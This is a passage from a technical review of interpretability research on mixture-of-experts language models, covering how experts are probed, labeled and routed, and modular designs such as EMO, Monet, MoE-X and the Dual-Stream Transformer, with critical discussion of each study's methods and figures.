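where $p$ is the share of tokens that have the concept. That is 0.67 if half of them do and 0.95 if nine in ten do. Herbst and colleagues balanced the two groups before they filtered the tokens, and they describe no rebalancing afterwards. An expert that mostly receives digits could therefore score well on digits with an uninformative neuron, and choosing the best expert would tend to pick out just such cases.

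Choosing the best expert also gives the mixtures an advantage, because they have more candidates that could score well by chance. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, and OLMo-7B has 32 layers. With 5,000 tokens per concept, a quarter of them held out for testing, an average OLMoE expert has about 156 test tokens and an OLMo layer has 1,250. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. Chance alone would then raise the best score to about 90% among the 1,024 experts, but only to about 82% among the 32 layers. Scoring the chosen expert on tokens that were not used to choose it would remove this advantage, but Herbst and colleagues do not mention doing this.

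The comparisons do include several controls. The probes were scored on tokens not used to train them, the dense models were also allowed to use their best layer, and most pairs of models were matched by active parameters. The OLMo comparison holds the total number of parameters roughly constant. None of these controls accounts for the filtered tokens or the larger number of candidate neurons. Even in the OLMo comparison, OLMoE's experts contain about 1,049,000 neurons, while OLMo-7B's feed-forward layers contain about 352,000.

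The method is suited to testing whether a model has a clean detector for a concept somewhere. It is less informative about a typical neuron, because it ignores all but the best-scoring experts. A neuron that separates digits from other tokens may also respond to something rare in the test data. The mixtures could well keep their advantage under a stricter test, since the toy networks showed a similar one, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

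### One label for each expert

Herbst and colleagues then interpreted each expert as a whole. They measured how active an expert was by multiplying the router's weight by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the token's representation, because an expert that the router selects may still contribute almost nothing. A language model labeled each expert in three to 12 words, using 20 of the short passages where this number peaked and the next tokens the expert was promoting there. A second language model used the label to judge 20 further passages, ten from the same expert's peaks and ten where other experts were active.

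They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored 1.0. Another completes terms from role-playing games, such as "damage" or "mana", and its label scored 0.82.

Low scores usually came from labels that were too narrow. One label described verbs of "achievement and overcoming" because the explaining model had based it on a few examples such as "defeat". The expert also promoted ordinary verbs, and the label matched only one of its ten passages. Labels with high scores can also be wrong. The label "proper names and locations from non-Western cultures" scored 0.88, but Herbst and colleagues looked closely and concluded that the expert responds to certain letter patterns. It was also active on part of "GuruFocus", the name of a financial website.

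To test whether a label predicts its expert's effect, they had a language model write new sentences from the label alone. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should be active on the second "the" and promote "room". They then ranked the 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. For 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, the labeled expert usually ranked first or in the top eight. The router did not select the labeled expert in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts.

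An expert that the router selects will usually rank in the top eight if its contribution is positive, because only eight experts run on any token. An average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% is unremarkable. The contrast between the two sets of sentences still shows that the labels predict when the router will select an expert. Herbst and colleagues present this as causal evidence, but they did not remove or change any expert, so the test doesn't show what the model would do without one.

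### Domain, token or task

The labels also bear on an older dispute about what experts specialize in. Papers on OLMoE and DeepSeek's models reported that experts specialize in broad domains, such as code or biology. Studies of OpenMoE and Mixtral found that routing mostly follows individual tokens and syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. On this view, the bracket-closing expert belongs to the domain of LaTeX, but "closing brackets" describes its work better than "LaTeX".

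They supported this with a measure that needs no labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related words, from ten broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. The bracket-closing expert scored 0.05 with ten clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Experts in OLMoE's late layers generally scored much higher with narrow clusters than with broad ones. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because merging clusters can never increase the score. The low scores with ten clusters are therefore better evidence that experts don't specialize in broad domains.

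Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routing can look like any of these things. A router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get a score for each expert, so for two tokens

$$\lVert Ph_1 - Ph_2 \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert\, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores and mostly the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter bound of the same kind and confirm the pattern in five models. Very different tokens can also get the same experts, because the router reduces each vector to far fewer numbers (from 2,048 to 64 in OLMoE).

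Whether routing follows the word or the topic then depends on what the vector contains at that layer. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code. The overlap was smaller in later layers, where the vector contains more information about the context. Training also matters. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts specialize so little because of how its developers initialized them, and that OpenMoE's experts ignored context because the model had not trained for long enough. So part of the old dispute may come from real differences between models.

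### The labels on ordinary text

Herbst and colleagues took their test passages from each expert's peaks, and half of the passages were positive examples. In normal use, an expert processes about one token in eight, and most of those tokens are far from its peaks. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested the same labeling method under conditions closer to normal use, with 15 passages per expert where the router had selected it and 85 where it had not. Always answering "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, as in Herbst and colleagues' test, and 0.26 when 15 in 100 are, as in *RouterInterp*.

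| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of its 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of them scored exactly zero. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter judge, so the drop from above 0.8 isn't due to the passages alone. They warn against comparing the absolute scores, but the comparison with the token list doesn't depend on the earlier scores.

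Their own method breaks each token's vector into features with a sparse autoencoder, then finds the 45 features that best predict whether the router will select the expert. A language model summarizes these in a longer description that can list several unrelated uses. One expert was active on both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Lasy and colleagues argue that such mixtures are typical. They took the 20 most predictive features for each expert and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with 17 if they had been assigned at random. They say that the features of an expert with a single topic would all fall into one group. That is a strict standard, because a broad domain such as medicine could reasonably cover several groups, and an expert with few important features is still judged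 on 20. The result is hard to reconcile with short labels, but the experts could still be somewhat coherent, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge.

They also explain why training might favor odd combinations. C directives and spices almost never occur in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little interference. This is superposition in an expert instead of a neuron. The loss that keeps all the experts in use may add to the effect by spreading tokens on the same topic across different experts when a batch covers few topics.

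### The experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, questioned whether experts specialize by domain. They ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model uses per token.

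The overlap between two domains' lists of top experts is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If OLMoE's eight-expert lists for physics and law share seven experts, the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. The average overlap was 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains therefore typically share seven or eight of their eight top experts, whereas two random lists would share one on average.

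Within these lists they looked for experts that ranked consistently high in nearly every domain, and called them the standing committee. A layer's committee had one to five members and received up to 70% of the total routing weight. Words such as "which" and "the" went to committee members whatever the subject, while technical terms were spread across many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a fixed core of experts handles reasoning and syntax, and that the others supply specialized knowledge.

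They read the router at the last token of each question, which limits what the overlap shows. By then the model has read everything and is about to choose an answer, usually a single letter, whether the subject is law or chemistry. Multiple-choice prompts also often end with the same word, so the last token is often the same. The vectors at that position are therefore likely to be similar, and the router sends similar vectors to the same experts. The overlap shows that the models use the same experts to answer multiple-choice questions in every subject, but they may still use different experts to read legal and chemical text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a model could use nearly identical experts in deep layers while reading unrelated prompts, but that the experts differed between prompts once it began to write.

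Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, which has no multiple-choice format. They again found small committees, with 12–66% of the routing weight, but in six of the 14 layers reported, the committee for web text shared no members with the one for MMLU. These results are hard to reconcile with a single core that serves every input, though a layer may well tend to concentrate its routing on a few experts for any given kind of input.

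Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than a third. These experts clearly matter for the test, but blocking other experts that the model uses just as heavily might do similar damage. The researchers list the lack of this comparison as a limitation.

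### Domains inside the experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for domains among the neurons within experts. They measured a neuron's importance for a body of text by

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

where $a(t)$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the router did not select the expert), and $w$ is the list of the neuron's output weights. The sum runs over all the tokens, not just the last.

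They used six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of other text, and code had a single group. They split each group's documents in half and, for each half, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. The two halves of a group shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, and different groups shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

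The measure includes the router's weight, so routing alone could produce some of this difference. To find out how much, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if domains differed only in how much they used each expert. An expert's neurons would then rank in the same order for every domain. If the expert contributed 40 neurons to the set for mathematics and 30 to the set for medicine, all 30 would be among the 40. On this assumption, different groups would share 29–49% of their neurons overall. The actual figures are much lower, so two domains that use the same expert rely on partly different neurons inside it.

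Vocabulary explains some of the remaining difference between groups. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the six to 11 tokens that occurred in every group, different groups shared more neurons, up to 48% in OLMoE. But the gap between same-group and cross-group sharing was still 74–91% of its original size. A model therefore uses different neurons for the same common token in a medical text and in code, which specialization by token alone cannot explain.

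The selected neurons also depended on the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their neurons, averaged over several selection sizes, while two samples in the same format shared 61–67%. So part of the apparent difference between domains is a difference in format. But domains remained distinct even among the multiple-choice groups, where two halves of the same group shared 59–75% of their neurons and different groups shared 17–25%.

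A tenth of the experts held 42–74% of the selected neurons, compared with about 10% if the neurons had been spread evenly. Experts still served several domains. Zhou and colleagues also looked only at neurons that belonged to a single group, and identified the experts that held more than their share of one group's neurons. These experts made up 13–23% of the total and held 66–83% of that group's neurons. The router sent these experts more tokens from that group than from the others, by 4 percentage points in one model and 14–26 in the other five.

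Zhou and colleagues also found that disabling the most important tenth of neurons for either chat group cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 70% to about chance. Disabling the same number of unimportant neurons had almost no effect. The important neurons are therefore necessary for the task, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they serve chat in particular or everything the model does.

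### Which disagreements are real

The sharpest apparent contradiction is between one study that found an overlap of 0.87 across domains and another that found 15–24%. The gap comes mostly from what they measured. The first compared lists of experts at the moment of answering, and the second compared sets of neurons over whole documents. Both studies included OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mathematics and law can use the same expert but depend on different neurons in it, just as Zhou and colleagues found for their groups. The studies also calculated overlap with different formulas, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

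Herbst and colleagues' clean neurons are compatible with Lasy and colleagues' mixed experts for a similar reason. An expert may have one group of neurons for C directives and another for spices, each with a single meaning, even though the inputs routed to the expert have no common theme. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy networks. If they are right about the causes, routing unrelated topics to one expert helps keep its neurons clean, because features that never occur together rarely interfere.

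The disputed accounts of expert specialization, by domain, token or task, are also less mutually exclusive than they first appeared. Routing depends more on the token in early layers and more on context in later ones. A task such as closing LaTeX brackets also belongs to a domain and involves only a few tokens.

Two disagreements remain. Herbst and colleagues claim that a short phrase can capture what most experts do, and Lasy and colleagues' results contradict this for ordinary text. The stricter judge explains some of the difference. But a short label describes an expert's strongest activity, and the activity is usually weaker when the router chooses an expert for a given word. The evidence favors Lasy and colleagues on whether short labels can explain those choices. Even their long descriptions are far from reliable. On gpt-oss-20b, the router had selected the expert in fewer than half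 of the passages that the descriptions picked out.

The other question concerns the standing committee, a fixed core of experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues believe this core is a natural result of sparse routing, and that losses which spread the work evenly across experts may be limiting models' performance. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that much of the specialization lies inside the experts, where a study of routing cannot detect it. To decide between these views, researchers would have to look for committees at every token of long and varied texts, then compare the damage from blocking a committee with the damage from blocking other busy experts.

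None of the later studies tested whether neurons in experts are cleaner than those in dense models, so the evidence for this still comes from Herbst and colleagues' probes. Zhou and colleagues compared mixtures only with one another, so the domain-specific neurons they found don't support the claim. Han and colleagues had found a similar pattern without imposed boundaries. These sets of neurons are also large, with 4,096 in each layer of OLMoE. They show where a model handles medical text, but a person would still have to work out what each neuron contributes.

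## Language models trained to be modular

Standard mixture-of-experts models are designed to save computation, and any organization among their experts is a by-product. Some researchers have instead built separation into the training objective or the wiring, to make a model's parts usable and understandable. Meeting one of these aims doesn't guarantee the other. A part is usable if someone can keep, remove or retrain it alone and get the expected change in the model's behavior. It is understandable if a person can tell what it computes. For example, a group of experts that holds most of a model's medical knowledge might run well as a small medical model even though nobody can explain what any of the experts does.

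### One pool of experts for each document

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses experts separately for each token, which makes the model hard to take apart. Even a purely medical text contains articles, prepositions and commas, and together its tokens use most of the experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) adds one rule to training, which requires the router to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from a shared pool. A document usually keeps to one subject, so the rule should send related texts to the same experts without anyone labeling the subjects.

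Let $p_t(i)$ be the router's probability for expert $i$ at token $t$, in a document of $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero and rescales the others:

$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)}$$

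Each token uses the experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. Suppose a medical document has three tokens and the layer has four experts:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "patient" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "fever" | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With a pool of two, the document gets experts 1 and 2. If each token uses one expert, a standard model would send "the" to expert 3. Here its probabilities become 0.67 for expert 1 and 0.33 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 1. In a legal document "the" would probably go somewhere else, which makes it hard for any expert to become the specialist for "the" in all kinds of text. (One extra expert in each layer runs on every token regardless of the pool, and it may take over some of this common work.)

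In shorter training runs, a model that always used pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but only 33.6% with all 128. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw the pool size $d$ at random for each document, from eight (the number of experts active per token) up to all the experts the router can choose. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

The pool rule also conflicts with the usual loss for keeping all the experts in use. For $n$ experts, that loss is

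$$n \sum_{i} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is its average probability. Perfectly even use gives a loss of 1. Suppose four devices each process one document, and each document spreads its tokens evenly over a different quarter of the experts. Across the four documents, use is perfectly even. But developers often compute the loss separately on each device, where it comes to 4, so training pushes every document's tokens out of their pool. This made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead combine the counts from all the devices, so that documents can differ from one another as long as the total is balanced.

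### What remains when most of the experts are gone

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, about one billion of them active per token, and was trained on one trillion tokens. For comparison, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same data. To build a small model for a subject, they averaged the router's probabilities over example questions and kept only the experts with the highest averages in each layer. A single example was enough to choose a good set of experts if it included a few solved questions.

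With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, and with an eighth it lost about 3. The standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU and both full models score about 42%, so a 15-point loss leaves the standard mixture barely above chance, while a 3-point loss leaves EMO with about five-sixths of its margin over guessing.

A model can also acquire some of this ability late. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the standard mixture after its trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during a final phase of 50 billion. The MMLU scores, in percent, were:

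| Experts kept per layer | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule in the final phase only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which covers miscellaneous subjects. In the shorter runs, subsets of EMO did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but they matched or beat such models on the named subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this as further evidence that abilities are located in particular groups of experts. That reading is fair, but the result also means that the method works best when the user knows the subject in advance.

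They describe the full model as matching the standard one. It is close, but it scores slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

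In a preliminary test of whether parts of the model could be maintained separately, the researchers trained a 32-expert subset further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the subset running alone.

This is good evidence that parts of the model are usable on their own, but all of it comes from keeping the relevant experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or for risky biomedical knowledge. Testing this would require removing those experts and showing that the others cannot do the same work. Even if a quarter of the experts is enough for medicine, the other three-quarters may also contain a good deal of medical knowledge.

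### Expert groups that follow topics

To see what the groups had in common, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, wrote a short label for each cluster. In the standard mixture the labels were mostly grammatical, such as "prepositions" and "definite articles". In EMO they were subjects, such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". (The grammatical account of standard experts differs from that of Herbst and colleagues, who found experts for narrow tasks such as closing brackets, but neither study found experts for broad subjects.)

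The training rule guarantees part of this result, because it makes tokens in one document share experts, but it does not guarantee that two documents about health will share them. A second comparison is a better test of whether documents on the same subject share experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min took 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 domains, averaged the router's activity for each domain, and compared the averages. If every document had an arbitrary pool of experts, these averages would look alike. In the standard mixture, the cosine similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs of domains (1 means the same pattern). In EMO it was below 0.4, and related domains were more similar than unrelated ones.

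The separation was clearest in the later layers. Herbst and colleagues saw a similar progression in standard models, where experts in early layers join pieces of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, and those in deeper layers supply domain knowledge. EMO also identifies a document's subject surprisingly quickly. First tokens have a cluster of their own, and the model usually uses a stable pattern of experts for the rest of the text.

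So a person can say roughly what a group of EMO's experts is for, which they couldn't do from the routing record of a standard mixture. This understanding is still coarse, because a quarter of the experts has about 3.5 billion parameters, and a label such as "health" describes the text they process without explaining what they compute. Lasy and colleagues tested whether labels for standard experts predict routing on new text, but Wang, Bhagia and Min did not do this for EMO. They suggest developers could watch for mismatches, such as a math answer that relies on experts for creative writing, but leave this for future work.

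### A penalty on connections between clusters

Modularity can also be a training goal in ordinary layers that have no router. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of their paper on cross-cluster modularity, divide the neurons on both sides of a layer into equal clusters and measure

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

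If a layer has two weights of 0.9 within clusters and two of 0.3 between them, $C$ is 1.62/1.80, or 0.9. Training minimizes the usual loss minus $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* had already described ways to make small networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues found that the choice of clusters hardly mattered, so they grouped neighboring neurons. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, further training with four clusters raised $C$ from 0.24, about what random clusters would give, to 0.97.

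Switching off all but one cluster tests whether that cluster is sufficient for a task, and switching off only that cluster tests whether it is necessary. In a small image classifier with four clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. The two tests together give stronger evidence that the network has separate parts than either would alone, and the result is easy to interpret because the classes have names.

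Golechha and colleagues measured the size of each class's circuit by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference to that class and recording the share of the network's parameters that remained. Circuits in networks trained without the penalty were on average 61% larger for ten classes of photographs and about 38% larger for handwritten digits. Some of the difference follows directly from the penalty. With four clusters, three-quarters of a layer's possible connections run between clusters, and training has already driven most of those close to zero, so the circuits have fewer connections to include. Golechha and colleagues also describe the circuits as disjoint, but their evidence comes from switching clusters on and off, and they do not report how many connections the pruned circuits share.

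They got a rather different result with GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained further on Wikipedia text with four clusters. They took 1,000 predictions that the intact model got right and tested each cluster alone. In the main text, they report how many clusters each prediction needs and conclude that most predictions in the modular model need only one or two. But they explain in an appendix that this number counts the clusters that fail when tested alone, so a count of one means that any of the other three is enough by itself.

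On that definition, the clusters in the modular language model are largely interchangeable, nearly the opposite of specialized. The penalty did make each cluster less dependent on the others. About 30% of the ordinary model's predictions needed more than one cluster, compared with about 1% of the modular model's. But the clusters seem to duplicate one another's work, as the well-separated sub-networks for handwritten digits did. The predictions may instead depend little on the clustered layers, since the rest of GPT-2 keeps running when a cluster is off.

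Cutting the connections also doesn't necessarily change how a network solves its task. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and wrap around at 113, as a clock does at 12. It solved the task with almost completely separate clusters. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled one found earlier in an ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm. Someone studying it would have fewer connections to search but would still have to work out the algorithm.

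### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

Two designs from 2025 aim to reduce superposition by making units small enough to respond to a single concept. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) give every layer 262,144 experts, hoping that this is enough for each to be monosemantic.

Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so they assemble them from parts. In one version, an expert consists of a bottom half, which reads the token's vector, and a top half, which writes the result:

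$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the bottom half, $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the top half, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Every bottom half can pair with every top half, so 512 of each, or 1,024 parts, give 262,144 experts. Another version, which performed better, splits each expert into a left and a right half. Park and colleagues also add a loss that penalizes uneven use and another that encourages the router to make confident choices.

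They then removed experts to test whether knowledge was separable, an experiment missing from EMO. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions by 5.5 points. Across 14 subjects, removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 2.7 points, with little effect on most of the others. The drops were selective but modest, given that models of this size score only about 10 points above guessing on MMLU.

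The effect was much larger in a version trained on computer code. Removing the experts for one programming language lowered the share of problems the model solved in that language by 9 to 31 points, and in other languages by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Park and colleagues also removed experts whose use correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77% and left average benchmark performance unchanged. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% and average performance by about 1 point.

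For comparison, they tried to remove subjects from OLMoE, but no expert met their criterion for belonging to a subject. They instead removed the most active expert for each subject, which did more damage elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the methods therefore removed different amounts of each model, but it agrees with EMO's finding that standard experts are poor units for removing or keeping a subject.

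The evidence that the experts are monosemantic is much weaker and consists mainly of examples. One expert responds to names of US states and another to chemical formulas. Park and colleagues also point to two experts that distinguish the "Bay" in "Bay Area" from the "Bay" in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten strongest examples for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The expert may respond to regional institutions, and its label is at best incomplete. Park and colleagues also had a Monet model describe its own experts, but its descriptions of an expert that responds to "cartilage" mention membranes and gelatinous substances and never cartilage.

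Over eight benchmarks, Monet's better version scored on average 0.6 to 1.7 points lower than dense models of about the same total size. Monet doesn't need sparse autoencoders, so it avoids the larger loss that comes from running a model through them. Gemma 2 2B's average fell by 10 points in one such setup and 23 in another.

### MoE-X: sparse activity inside the experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes neuron activity inside the experts sparser instead of adding more experts. It treats a mixture as one very wide layer containing all the experts' neurons, with those of unselected experts set to zero. In a standard mixture, nearly all of a selected expert's neurons are active to some degree. The paper's model, MoE-X, uses ReLU to set most of them to zero. In a small model with 4,096 neurons in its selected experts, this reduced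 the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

The router then favors the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose of sparse routing, so Yang and colleagues estimate the number. They treat an expert's incoming weights as draws from normal distributions, which means that the input to each neuron is also normally distributed, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a neuron is active is then

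$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If an expert has 2,048 neurons and $\mu/\sigma$ is −1, about 325 should be active. If it is −2, only about 47 should be, so the router prefers that expert. In tests, the estimates tracked the true numbers closely.

Yang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games so that they could measure interpretability against known facts. For each fact about the board, they found the neuron that best predicted it, and they called the average of these neurons' F1 scores coverage. A separate reconstruction score measures how well the neurons' activity reveals the state of the board.

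| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, top and bottom halves | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X improves on a standard mixture mainly in reconstruction, and hardly at all in coverage. Most of the reconstruction gain comes from ReLU. A version with ReLU and an ordinary router scored 0.829, compared with 0.740 for the new router without ReLU. MoE-X used the same number of parameters per token as the dense model but had four times as many neurons in total, which gave it more candidates for the best neuron. Mixtures had the same advantage in Herbst and colleagues' probes.

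Both versions of Monet did worse than the dense model. Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet's assembled experts cannot act independently. If one of the several routing heads in a layer selects bottoms 1 and 2 and tops 1 and 2, all four combinations run, so the head cannot use experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without the other two. This objection seems right, but the chess test scored individual neurons, while Park and colleagues' claim is about experts. The test also used small models trained on chess notation, so it doesn't show whether Monet's experts are monosemantic in ordinary text.

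For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues used a language model to describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and predict from the descriptions where each would be active. The test included passages with both strong and weak activity, which is stricter than using only the passages where a neuron is most active. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. The medium MoE-X did better, but it was also larger than the GPT-2 model the autoencoder was trained on.

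MoE-X lost little performance. On one collection of web text, the small version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard mixture and 22.8 for GPT-2 (lower is better). Adding the sparse autoencoder raised GPT-2's perplexity to 31.6. MoE-X used about 45% more active parameters than GPT-2 in this comparison, so the standard mixture is the fairer baseline. The medium MoE-X did better than the standard mixture on two of four text collections and worse on the other two.

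Park and colleagues showed that removing groups of Monet's experts has fairly predictable effects, but they hardly tested whether each expert has a single meaning. Yang and colleagues tested the meaning of single neurons in MoE-X much more carefully, but did not remove any to see what the model would lose.

### Experts with assigned names

In the designs described so far, someone has to work out after training what each part does. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns the roles before training. It turns the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modeled on networks in the human brain. The experts first train on a small set of examples matched to their roles, then the router learns to choose among the experts, and finally the whole model trains on a much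 larger set of general instructions. The early stages steer the experts toward their assigned roles, but the last stage could in principle undo this.

The experts appear to keep their roles. Removing one substantially lowered scores on benchmarks that require its domain. Sending more tokens to the social expert than to the logic expert also changed the style of the model's answers, so users can adjust the model's behavior without retraining it. The full model matched or outperformed comparable models on reasoning tests, including GSM8K.

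AlKhamissi (2026) also reports on the project's website that removing the least relevant expert, such as the social one for math, improved the results further. This is weaker evidence of separate functions than it appears, because on MMLU and another set of tests the figures show the best result from removing at most one expert. With four experts, that is the best of five versions, including the intact model. It can never score below the intact model and will often score above it by chance.

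AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to check whether the experts' names fit their roles. The method locates a function by comparing activity on two contrasting kinds of material. The tests generally picked out units in the experts with the matching roles. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues report on an earlier version of the website that the test for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, found no units in the social expert. They suspect that the set of test examples was too small.

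A name such as "logic" makes an expert's domain easy to check, as the names *find* and *filter* did for the early module networks. But "logic" covers a far broader job, and the design doesn't show how the expert does it. Han and colleagues had found a similar division in ordinary language models, so staged training may matter less for creating this division than for putting each part in a known place.

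### The cost of stricter separation

Most of these studies compare one modular design with one standard design. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) vary how strict the separation is and measure how much performance is lost at each step.

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its results to a single running vector for each token. Kerce and Fox split this vector into two streams. Only attention, the step that moves information between tokens, can write to the token stream, and only the feed-forward networks can write to the context stream. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, and Kerce and Fox also restrict how the heads' channels mix. With six heads and a vector of 516 numbers, an unrestricted mixing step has 516², or about 266,000, weights. If each head can mix only its own 86 numbers, the step has about 44,000. A compromise called Kronecker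 mixing uses 36 weights, one for each ordered pair of heads (including each head with itself), so a person can read how the heads mix from a six-by-six table.

| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or feed-forward networks | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These percentages make the drop in performance look smaller than it is, because the loss is a logarithm. A rise in loss from 2.42 to 2.62 increases perplexity by about 22%, and Kronecker mixing increases it by about 6%. The unrestricted model in this table already has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the streams raised the loss by about 3%, so the drop relative to an ordinary transformer is probably larger than the table suggests. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters and trained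 on grade-school teaching materials. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that the drop may grow for larger models and more varied text.

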